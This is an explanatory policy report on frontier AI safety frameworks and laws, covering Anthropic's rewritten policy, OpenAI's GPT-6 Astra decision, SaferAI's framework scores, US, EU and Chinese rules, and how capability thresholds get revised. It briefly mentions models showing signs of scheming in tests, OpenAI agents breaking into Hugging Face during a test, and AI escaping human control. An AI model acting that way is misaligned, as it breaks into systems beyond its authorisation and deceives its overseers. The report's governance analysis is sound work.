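Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the rewriting. He had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies. He describes three original aims: to make companies build safeguards with urgency, to test practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. A long voluntary pause was not a core aim. He doesn't think a responsible company should commit to slowing down alone when others won't, though he can imagine circumstances in which it should.

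Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked well when its targets were ambitious but achievable. The policy led many teams across Anthropic to cooperate on filters for dangerous requests, and he doubts the company would otherwise have made them so robust. The security targets for later levels were out of reach, and he thinks they distorted the company's judgment. Declaring that a model had reached one of those levels would have required a pause, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, this is a serious problem for milestone policies in general, because a burdensome step gives the people who measure the milestone a reason to find that a model hasn't reached it.

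Critics say Anthropic broke a promise. One recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Others say people made career decisions because of the pledge. They expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to abandon the pause. They argue that a company has not committed to anything if its leaders can rewrite a commitment whenever they think keeping it would be unwise.

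Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise, but says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what. His 2024 primer contains support for both sides. It described companies delaying AI development, if needed, until safeguards were ready, but also suggested escape clauses for companies whose less careful rivals were close to overtaking them.

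Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it published its reasons for doing so. But it did not rely on the exception it had written for this problem, which applied only if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic did not claim that this had happened, and it acknowledged that the situation it feared, where one developer paused while others raced ahead, "has not yet arisen". It dropped the pledge because it expected that keeping the pledge would be a mistake. People who relied on it therefore have a fair complaint, even if the new policy is wiser.

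Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better to admit this than to keep a commitment the company won't follow. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to the public, and they don't expect a Risk Report to have the same effect. Using the escape clause could also have warned the public, because Anthropic would have had to say publicly that its own models were part of a dangerous situation. Karnofsky thinks this would have alarmed very few people, and that other companies would have learned to drop commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

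### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, barred the company from further developing any model still rated "Critical" after safeguards.

OpenAI later revised the framework but left in a promise to "halt further development" at the Critical level, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which assessed the revised version. The paper treats this as a commitment to stop if safeguards are insufficient and gives OpenAI 50% for it, tied for the highest score among twelve companies. It also notes that the promise doesn't cover withdrawing a model already in use.

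Other parts of the framework give OpenAI's leaders a great deal of discretion. The leaders make all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". A Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes recommendations, but the leaders can decide without it. A board committee can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI describes the required security in detail for models at the "High" level, one step below Critical, but not for Critical models. Outsiders therefore have no standard for judging when OpenAI has done enough to resume work.

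In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company paused some of its work. In September it classified Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity and released it with restrictions.

The framework probably had some influence on this outcome. OpenAI had defined the level years before it had a model that might reach it, and it acted while the evidence was still uncertain, as a buffer requires. It also gave its new flagship model the most serious rating, though it could have argued for a lower one.

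A reader who knew only the promise to "halt further development" would probably not have expected OpenAI to pause some work and then release Astra the following month. OpenAI could argue that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and even the 2023 rule applied only to the rating after safeguards. Without a published standard for Critical safeguards, nobody outside the company can check that argument against the framework. If the revised wording was still in force, it would have allowed OpenAI's leaders to stop work for a year or to release Astra within weeks. The framework made OpenAI assess the danger and respond, but left its leaders to judge whether to release the model.

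### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* shows that this much discretion is common. Researchers at SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas. A score of 0% means the company does not mention the subject, and 100% means exemplary treatment. A phrase such as "we may consider" earns less than "we will".

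Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The table gives the median for each area and the score of an imaginary company that copied the best practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median | All the best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
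| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Governance has the widest gap, perhaps because companies could borrow practices such as risk committees and internal audits from banking but mostly haven't. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audits. In risk analysis, even the combined best practices score poorly, which suggests that the industry hasn't yet developed good methods.

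Nine companies scored zero for looking for dangers nobody had yet identified, and the others scored no more than 10%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. The median score for measures against losing control of AI systems was 6%.

Only four companies scored as high as 50% for their promises to stop development: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Even these promises were heavily qualified. Meta would stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so the threshold might not apply if a rival's model could do the same. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

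The assessment also found companies weakening their commitments without a clear explanation. Google DeepMind had promised to update the safety arguments for its models after testing, but changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework in February 2025. That July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and in August it published its final framework without the thresholds. xAI did not break a formal commitment, since the framework had only been a draft, but it removed the thresholds soon after they would have started to matter, as the commitment problem predicts.

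The scores are a better guide to what companies have promised than to how safely they behave. A company can score well with a threshold that is much too high, or badly because it doesn't publish its good practices. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding and comes from industries with decades of experience. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The assessment closed before version 3.0 appeared, so Anthropic's 34% is for the earlier policy, which still contained the pause pledge.

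### Making a promise more likely to hold

An escape clause makes a promise easier to keep, since a company no longer has to pause while a rival carries on. It can also turn the least careful company's behavior into everyone's standard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all had clauses that let them take their competitors' safeguards into account. If one company lowers its safeguards, the others can claim that lowering theirs adds little risk, and each claim may be true even as the total danger grows. A company could limit this by specifying what evidence about a rival would activate the clause, announcing when it used the clause, and setting a date for the exception to expire. Anthropic's 2024 clause had no expiry date, but it usefully required the company to acknowledge the danger and lobby for regulation, which would have made using the clause embarrassing.

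Outside auditors can discover that a company has broken a promise if they are asked to check the right things. Anthropic hires a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed its main procedures. That reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time without considering whether the model was safe.

The external review in version 3.0 is more substantial. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, they see a nearly complete report, and they can publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. This freedom to publish is an improvement, because none of the twelve companies that SaferAI assessed had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. However, Anthropic is required to commission a review only when a model is highly capable and the public report omits information readers need to judge the risk. Since April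 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request one at other times. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, and because a Risk Report covers models that are already public, their advice may come too late to affect a release.

Publishing the reasons for a change makes it harder to weaken a policy quietly. Anthropic explained its change at length, so outsiders can argue about it in detail, whereas the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind came to light through line-by-line comparison. But having to explain a broken promise is a weak deterrent. In the example, Alpha would lose $2 billion in reputation to save $5 billion, and a good explanation might reduce that loss.

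Concern for its reputation is more likely to make a company keep smaller promises. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals, or require the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Such promises would burden the company far less than a pause, so it would have little reason to break them. The promises should still be demanding enough to matter. By early April 2026, Anthropic had met its published goal of launching ambitious security projects, but launching a project is much easier than making it succeed. Anthropic sensibly replaced the goal with more detailed ones.

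Commitments that depend on what rivals do come closest to solving Alpha's problem. If Alpha and Beta each promise to pause if the other does, they can reach the outcome worth 9 to each, and neither risks pausing alone. But Beta could gain $4 billion by pretending to pause. Alpha gets 3 if it pauses and Beta cheats. If Alpha refuses to pause, both carry on and it gets 8. Pausing is therefore worthwhile only if Alpha is at least 83% sure Beta is really pausing.

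Companies rarely have such good information about each other. Anthropic will match its competitors' safeguards only if it has strong evidence about every competitor with highly capable models, and it expects that it often won't know enough. An auditor could help if several companies gave it access and let it tell the others whether each was keeping its promise. This would be more useful to Alpha than a report on its own conduct, because Alpha lacks evidence about Beta. The arrangement would still fail if one leading company refused to take part, since the others could not be sure that the pause was mutual.

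## Giving milestones legal force

Alpha and Beta, the two companies in the earlier example, could both pause if a law required it, and neither would have to trust the other. A law can also stop a company from rewriting a promise once keeping it becomes expensive. How much it achieves depends on who chooses the milestone and who decides that a model has reached it. Legislators have three main options:

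- write the milestone and the resulting duty into the law
- make each company set and publish its own milestones
- let an official act on a judgment that a model has become too dangerous

| Design | Speed | Certainty | Room for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone in the law | Immediate, if legislators chose the right milestone | High | Companies can stay just below the line |
| Milestones set by companies | As fast as the company chooses to act | Low, since frameworks differ and can change | Companies can write vague or lenient thresholds |
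| Judgment by an official | Days, if the official is willing | Low, since nobody knows beforehand what will prompt an order | Officials can punish some companies and spare others |

Most real laws and bills combine these designs.

### A compute figure in Europe

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example of a numerical threshold written into law. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The company must then evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Officials don't first have to show that the model is dangerous, which suits a threshold based on compute because compute is only loosely connected to danger.

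Suppose the company's tests then show that the model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The Act doesn't prescribe a response to that particular capability. The company has a general duty to reduce the risk and can use a voluntary code of practice to show that it has complied, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. If the Commission is not satisfied, it can demand more safeguards, restrict the model's sale or recall the model, and it can fine a company that refuses. Europe therefore uses a fixed number to trigger scrutiny but lets officials decide whether to take the severe steps.

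In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter rule based on compute for the United States. Their bill would require any developer whose systems crossed a compute threshold to submit its models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Department of Energy would run the program. Companies could predict when the rule would apply to them, but they could also avoid it by training a capable model with slightly less compute.

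### Thresholds that companies choose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards it will add when a model passes one of the company's thresholds. New York's RAISE Act is nearly identical and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual outside audits from 2028.

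The table shows what happens under each law, and under Europe's, when a model reaches a dangerous capability level.

| Law | What the company must do | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Reduce the systemic risk | The Commission can restrict or recall the model |
| California's SB 53 | Apply the safeguards in its own framework | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation |
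| New York's RAISE Act | Apply the safeguards in its own framework | The attorney general can seek up to $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Apply the safeguards in its own framework | Outside auditors check the company every year |

What a company must do under these laws depends on how its framework is worded. A company that has promised to install strong filters before releasing a model that passes its biology threshold must install them, but one that has promised only to consider filters complies once it has considered them. The laws therefore give companies a reason to promise less, because breaking a strong promise is illegal but making a weak one is not. The median framework in SaferAI's assessment scored 18%, so many frameworks contain little to enforce.

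The fines are also too small to be much of a deterrent. Alpha could save $5 billion by breaking its promise to pause, so a $1 million penalty would hardly affect its decision. The laws probably work mainly through publicity, since a company that breaks its own published rules now also faces a lawsuit. But the laws don't stop a company from weakening those rules. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026.

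Incident reporting is the part of the California and New York laws most useful to a government that wants warning. California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. But developers only have to report once an incident has happened, and a model can reach a dangerous capability long before then.

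### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most detailed federal proposal, combines all three designs. Six members of Congress, three from each party, introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The act sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

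| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Publish and follow a framework, with an annual outside audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Pay a licensed outside verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

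Companies would still choose the thresholds in their frameworks, but a new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for them. An ordinary auditor checks whether a company has followed its framework, but the verifier would go further and judge whether the framework is good enough. The verifier would report to the government at least every six months.

The verifier would have to apply a difficult standard, under which safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of certain kinds of incident that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Because this milestone depends on estimated risk, two competent verifiers could easily disagree, and a company would have a reason to hire the more optimistic one.

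A verifier can't stop a model. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who may suspend or restrict the model's development, sale or use inside the company. Suppose the Secretary does so on 1 March:

1. The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The company normally gets a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
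2. The company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing.
3. If it waits until that day, the Secretary has until 10 April to hold the hearing and decide.
4. The provisional order expires on 15 April, so the Secretary must issue a final order by then.
5. A final order issued that day lasts until 14 July. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

This is fast enough to help against a sudden jump in capability, if someone notices it. It also gives one official great power over a company. Apart from constitutional claims, no court can review the provisional order during those 45 days. If a halt costs $1 billion a week, as in the earlier example, a mistaken order could cost the company more than $6 billion before a judge considers it.

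The bill contains several protections against abuse. The Secretary must explain each final order in writing, state what would end it, and notify Congress within three days. A second provisional order against the same activity requires materially different facts. No other part of the government, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. However, officials could still use another power, such as export controls, and give a different reason.

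The fine for defying an order is up to $10 million a day. A company losing $1 billion a week to a halt, or about $143 million a day, would gain far more by defying the order than it would pay in fines. Prison is the stronger deterrent, since anyone who willfully violates an order, or directs others to, faces up to ten years.

No test result obliges the Secretary to use the emergency power. The Secretary "may" act on an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines only as one that is "present or impending", so an official who wanted to protect a favored company or avoid upsetting the stock market could wait. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing the danger, a final order must include an assessment that uses them, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish such methods.

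Congress could fix this without making the halt automatic. It could require the Commerce Department to publish a test and a score for each major danger. When a model reached the score, the Secretary would have ten days to issue an order or explain publicly why none was needed. Companies would know what to expect, and officials could still correct a false alarm.

### A shutdown power triggered by incidents

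Representative Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, has proposed giving a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems and report certain incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day.

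An incident is easier to recognize than a capability level, but the bill's definitions leave out some of the most worrying cases. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model has no earnings from the previous year, so the bill apparently wouldn't cover it when people knew least about it. The bill also excludes incidents that happen during structured testing and systems that the company doesn't offer to others.

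Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. That break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

### The plans from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal law in June 2026, and they disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release. OpenAI's plan would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the government's AI testing office, before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block the model. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

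Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that an evaluator is not a gate if it can't withhold permission. The deadline makes this worse, because the requirement weakens as the evaluator gets busier. Suppose CAISI has 60 days to test each model, each test takes 30 days, and it can run two tests at a time. If five companies submit models in the same week, CAISI finishes four by the deadline and the fifth goes on sale untested. A company could deliberately submit its model in a busy week to avoid testing.

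OpenAI's reason for this design deserves some weight, because a single office that can block any model could delay useful products or favor one company. Khan accepts that keeping the government out of this role protects a legitimate liberal value. For ordinary harms, publicity before a release and lawsuits afterwards may be enough. But damages can't reverse a biological attack, and publishing an evaluator's warning doesn't prevent the developer from releasing the model.

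Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it misses the deadline, or enough funding to keep up. In the example, an extra 30 days would let it test the fifth model. The House draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act implied a budget of about $100 million a year, and IFP recommends at least $84 million. Khan expects hiring experts to be a bigger problem than computing, because AI companies can pay them far more.

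Anthropic's plan, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, in a system modeled on aviation regulation. This is much closer to a real milestone policy because the company can't refuse the consequence of a bad result. However, a release can be reversed only while the developer still controls the weights, so models with published weights would have to be tested before publication. The tests also need a clear definition of failure. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop measures of how far AI is improving itself, with help from the companies it measures. Khan warns that whoever defines such a benchmark in effect decides what counts as dangerous.

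### Congress after the midterm elections

None of these plans was close to becoming law in the autumn of 2026. In September, Representative Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a committee hearing in November, and said the pieces of his wider AI package could come to a vote together in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers and will take control in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Lieu wanted to pass his shutdown bill before then, but it was still in committee in late November.

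The largest dispute is over what would happen to the state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Technology companies want a single national standard. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, the head of an industry association argues that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, replies that a three-year ban on state rules would be "a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit comes from the June draft, and the bill as introduced has no limit, so his objection applies to it even more strongly.

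Khan warned that Congress could remove working state laws before the federal replacement was ready. The FRONTIER Act gives companies at least a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, and very large developers don't need a verifier until a year after the government has licensed one that has room for clients. The Act sets no such delay for overriding state laws. If courts read the override as covering existing state duties, companies could spend a year with weaker obligations than they have now.

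Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's other lead sponsor, proposed a better arrangement on 19 November. Her outline would override weaker state laws but keep stricter ones, making the federal rules a minimum. A simple addition would be to leave every state duty in place until its federal equivalent takes effect.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest from both parties in rules for frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain, because Donald Trump will still be president. He has encouraged the industry to police itself, and the accord he signed with AI executives in September is voluntary, as Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports. He is probably more likely to sign a bill that only requires disclosure than one that can halt a model.

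### Emergency planning in China

A national law can make Alpha and Beta pause together, but not if Beta is in another country. China already requires AI companies to register public-facing models that could influence public opinion and to pass a security assessment before release. These checks mostly concern content, such as whether a model upholds "core socialist values", rather than catastrophic capabilities.

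Zhang and colleagues see a better foundation for milestones in China's emergency planning, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides the response to any emergency into four phases, and the first two closely resemble a company's safety framework:

| Phase | Equivalent for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Set capability thresholds and plan safeguards for each one |
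| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly for dangerous capabilities |
| Response and rescue | Restrict the model and report the incident |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate what failed and update the safeguards |

They recommend that China make such frameworks compulsory, along with tests for catastrophic risks. So far, China's emergency guidelines for AI resemble company frameworks mainly in structure. The guidelines cover all four phases and ask companies to prepare and to monitor continuously before anything goes wrong. But their four levels grade the severity of incidents, whereas a company's framework grades the capabilities of a model, so a test result alone can require new safeguards.

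A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI comes closer. It sets "yellow lines" that call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines" that can lead to limits on further development or release. In this report's terms, a yellow line is a trigger, a red line is a milestone, and the distance between them is the buffer. Chinese companies have been slow to adopt such plans. Three joined the Seoul commitments, but none had published the safety framework it promised.

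Chinese officials have the discretion to act quickly without a formal trigger. When an AI agent called OpenClaw spread through companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies over data security concerns. But a foreign government deciding whether to slow its own companies would want to know in advance what would make China act.

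### A treaty with a condition

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in late 2024 to provide that assurance. The countries that signed it, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes would set that threshold. Development could continue until AI reached it, so a country that doubted the danger would give up little by signing.

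The proposal would also let developers continue past that point if they could show a regulator that the risk of losing control was below a level such as 0.002% a year, or one in 50,000, a figure it takes from nuclear reactors. The AI Futures Project's illustrative ceiling of 1% a month is about 6,000 times looser. Nobody can yet estimate AI risks that finely, so no developer could honestly meet this standard. The exception would either turn the treaty into a ban or invite unreliable estimates.

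One critic asked whether the plan amounted to racing to the brink and hoping to stop there. A large enough buffer would answer much of this objection, since the institutes could call a halt well short of the danger. Each country would also need to know that the other had stopped, which seems harder because the methods for checking data centers are not ready. The institutes would also have to agree on a test result, and each might face pressure from its own government to find that the other country had reached the limit first.

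IFP recommends a smaller step, in which the United States would use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. The guidelines would not bind either government, but the two could use them to agree on which tests to run and which results should cause alarm. Both countries could then put the same triggers into their own laws, and a later treaty would have something definite to enforce.

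## Revising milestones with industry and academic input

A trigger that seems sensible now may be badly placed in two years. OpenAI wrote its first safety framework in December 2023, when GPT-4 was the latest publicly available model. By early 2025, tests of later models had revealed signs of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* points out that the framework did not cover this danger.

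Someone therefore has to add thresholds for new dangers, remove those that prove harmless to cross, and recalculate triggers when AI progress speeds up or slows down. But anyone who can correct a threshold can also remove it because complying has become expensive.

### What each party knows and wants

AI companies know the most about the technology. They test models months before outsiders see them and know what a safeguard costs to run and how often it blocks legitimate customers. But they also pay for the safeguards, so they have a reason to prefer a trigger that none of their models will soon reach. A rich company may instead favor rules that its smaller rivals can't afford.

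Academics and outside evaluators can design tests without a product to sell. A virologist also knows which laboratory steps beginners tend to fail, and an AI engineer may not. But evaluators need a company's permission to study its unreleased models, and may fear losing that access if they publish harsh findings. Some academics have business ties to AI companies, and a researcher who has spent years studying one danger may overrate it.

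Governments have secret intelligence about who is trying to build weapons or steal models, and only they can make a threshold binding. IFP suggests that the National Security Agency tell the government's AI testers how much AI helps in its own intelligence work, so that the testers can check published test scores against that experience. However, governments also want their own AI industries to win, and an agency that hacks foreign networks may even welcome a capability that a threshold is meant to guard against.

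### A survey of 166 experts

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts who should make these decisions. In autumn 2024, the researchers, from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI policy experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. The survey had 98 statements to rate on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 166 people who took part, 116 finished it. Universities, governments, companies and civil society each accounted for between a fifth and about a quarter of the participants.

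| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that also include academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

Participants most wanted input from academic and research institutions (1.43), followed by companies (1.12) and the general public (0.66). Some warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. Participants gave a neutral score to an arrangement in which governments supervise companies with no other parties involved.

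They also strongly agreed that thresholds should be "future-proof" (1.47), by which the researchers meant frequently updated, though some participants may have thought it meant never needing updates. They agreed even more strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54), so they apparently wanted frequent updates but did not fully trust the people who would make them.

Participants disagreed most about whether some thresholds should use training compute, a statement that averaged 0.28. They agreed much more that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20). Participants from companies tended to oppose using compute to choose models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the others tended to support it (0.79). Company participants were also less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model passes a capability threshold (0.5, compared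 with 1.33).

Self-interest would explain both differences, because compute is hard to misreport and a public body might intervene. But people in companies may also know more about compute's flaws as a measure. Comparing two groups on 98 statements will usually produce a few apparent differences by chance, so somebody should repeat the survey before anyone relies on these differences.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and that their questions may have implied that they were. The survey is therefore better evidence about who should set thresholds than about whether they should be set at all.

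### Five ways to revise a threshold

Existing laws and proposals divide the work differently.

| Procedure | Who drafts | Who decides | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Independent experts | The Commission and member states approve it, and companies choose whether to sign | The AI Act sets no interval |
| EU compute threshold | The Commission | The Commission, unless Parliament or member states object | When technology requires it |
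| California's definitions | The state's Department of Technology | The legislature | Every year, starting by January 2027 |
| IFP's proposed US guidelines | CAISI | CAISI | No schedule |
| Frontier Safety Policies Plus | Companies, then standards bodies | Each company adopts the standard | About three years for a typical international standard |

**The EU code.** Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI had the widest participation:

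1. In September 2024, the Commission's AI Office brought together nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments.
2. Independent experts led working groups and published a first draft in November.
3. Participants commented in writing, and AI companies also had separate workshops with the experts.
4. After two more drafts, the experts delivered the final text in July 2025.
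5. The Commission and member states judged the code adequate in August, and companies chose whether to sign.

The separate workshops and the freedom to refuse to sign both gave companies extra influence. Drafters who want signatures have a reason to weaken the provisions the largest companies dislike most. Meta did not sign, although the AI Act still applies to it. Companies that sign must reassess their own frameworks at least once a year and record how and why they changed them.

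The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations without a new law. It must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object and can extend this by another three. This is much faster than passing the AI Act itself, which took more than three years.

A scientific panel independent of AI companies can also warn the Commission that a model below the threshold poses a systemic risk. The Commission may then place that model under the stricter rules. This partly solves the problem that a model such as GPT-5 can be more capable than a predecessor that used more compute. However, the panel cannot veto a Commission decision to raise the threshold for everyone.

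Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It has to consider the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. The legislature would still need to pass a bill to change the definitions.

This review covers only which companies the law applies to. Each large developer reviews its own dangerous-capability thresholds once a year and must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. So California has an outside review for the compute figure but leaves the more important capability thresholds to the companies.

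IFP wants CAISI to take input publicly when it writes the proposed US guidelines on rapid AI improvement. IFP lists seven American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, SSI and Thinking Machines), as well as foreign AI companies, suppliers such as Nvidia, and outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo.

IFP doesn't present the list as complete, but three of its four groups consist of companies. It doesn't include universities, civil society, specialists in biological weapons or the people an accident would harm. They could still comment, but a professor with a few free hours would be competing with companies that employ full-time policy teams. CAISI could reduce this imbalance by reserving places for academics and paying them for their time.

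In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research proposes that companies first agree on a preliminary list of precursors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would then bring in academics and governments to turn the list into a formal standard. Each company would refer to the standard in its own policy and commit to safeguards for particular precursors.

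Pistillo would also tie revisions to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. For example, a company's policy might require a certain level of security for a model that can automate research. If the company couldn't argue persuasively that this level is enough, it would have to strengthen the policy. Revisions would then depend on evidence about safety rather than on a fixed schedule.

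One objection is that setting standards may take too long. An ISO standard usually takes about three years, and a capability that doubles every four months would grow 512-fold in that time. Experts may also never agree on which skills precede a danger. Pistillo replies that experts can start with the precursors they do agree on, and that companies can use the preliminary list while the standards bodies work. He cites an industry group's energy-efficiency test for computer servers, which later became part of an international standard.

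The comparison with servers is only partly reassuring, because an AI company could face a costly halt if the standard included a skill its models already had. The preliminary list shapes the later debate, and companies writing it could leave that skill out. Outside evaluators should therefore help with both that list and the formal standard. The safety cases may also be weak. Pistillo cites one researcher's estimate that companies have less than a 20% chance of producing ones that give high assurance.

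### Learning or weakening

A company that relaxes a threshold will usually say it did so because it learned something, and that may be true. Anthropic is a useful test case because it publishes a log of its changes with the reasons for them. The table lists five changes it made in 2024 and 2025.

| Change | Anthropic's reason | Grounds for suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: the ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggers stronger safeguards by itself | At the level it first considered, this ability would not need them | Anthropic was judging its own threshold |
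| October 2024: the interval between full tests doubles to six months | Frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests | Its latest tests had been three days late |
| October 2024: the fixed sixfold buffer disappears | The science could not support a precise figure | Tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer |
| March 2025: Anthropic drops its promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels | It expected to need the current level's safeguards soon |
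| May 2025: security no longer has to stop insiders with access to the model's weights | Such theft adds little to the risks in question | The stronger safeguards took effect eight days later |

A revision can reflect what a company has learned and also weaken its commitment. Anthropic itself disclosed that the tests were late and said the delay had made them better. Six months may well be a more sensible interval, but a company that lengthens a deadline after missing it has also made its commitment easier to meet.

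The March 2025 change caused an argument that May. Anthropic had promised in its 2023 policy to define safety level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company was treating Claude Opus 4 as a level 3 model without having publicly defined level 4. This was partly right. The policy then in force described the capabilities that would require level 4 safeguards, so Anthropic could test for them, but left most details of the safeguards to a future update.

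### The eight days before Claude Opus 4

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025. Anthropic called it a "minor revision" because it amended only a footnote about which thieves its level 3 security had to stop. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excluded all insiders working for a foreign state and all "sophisticated" insiders.

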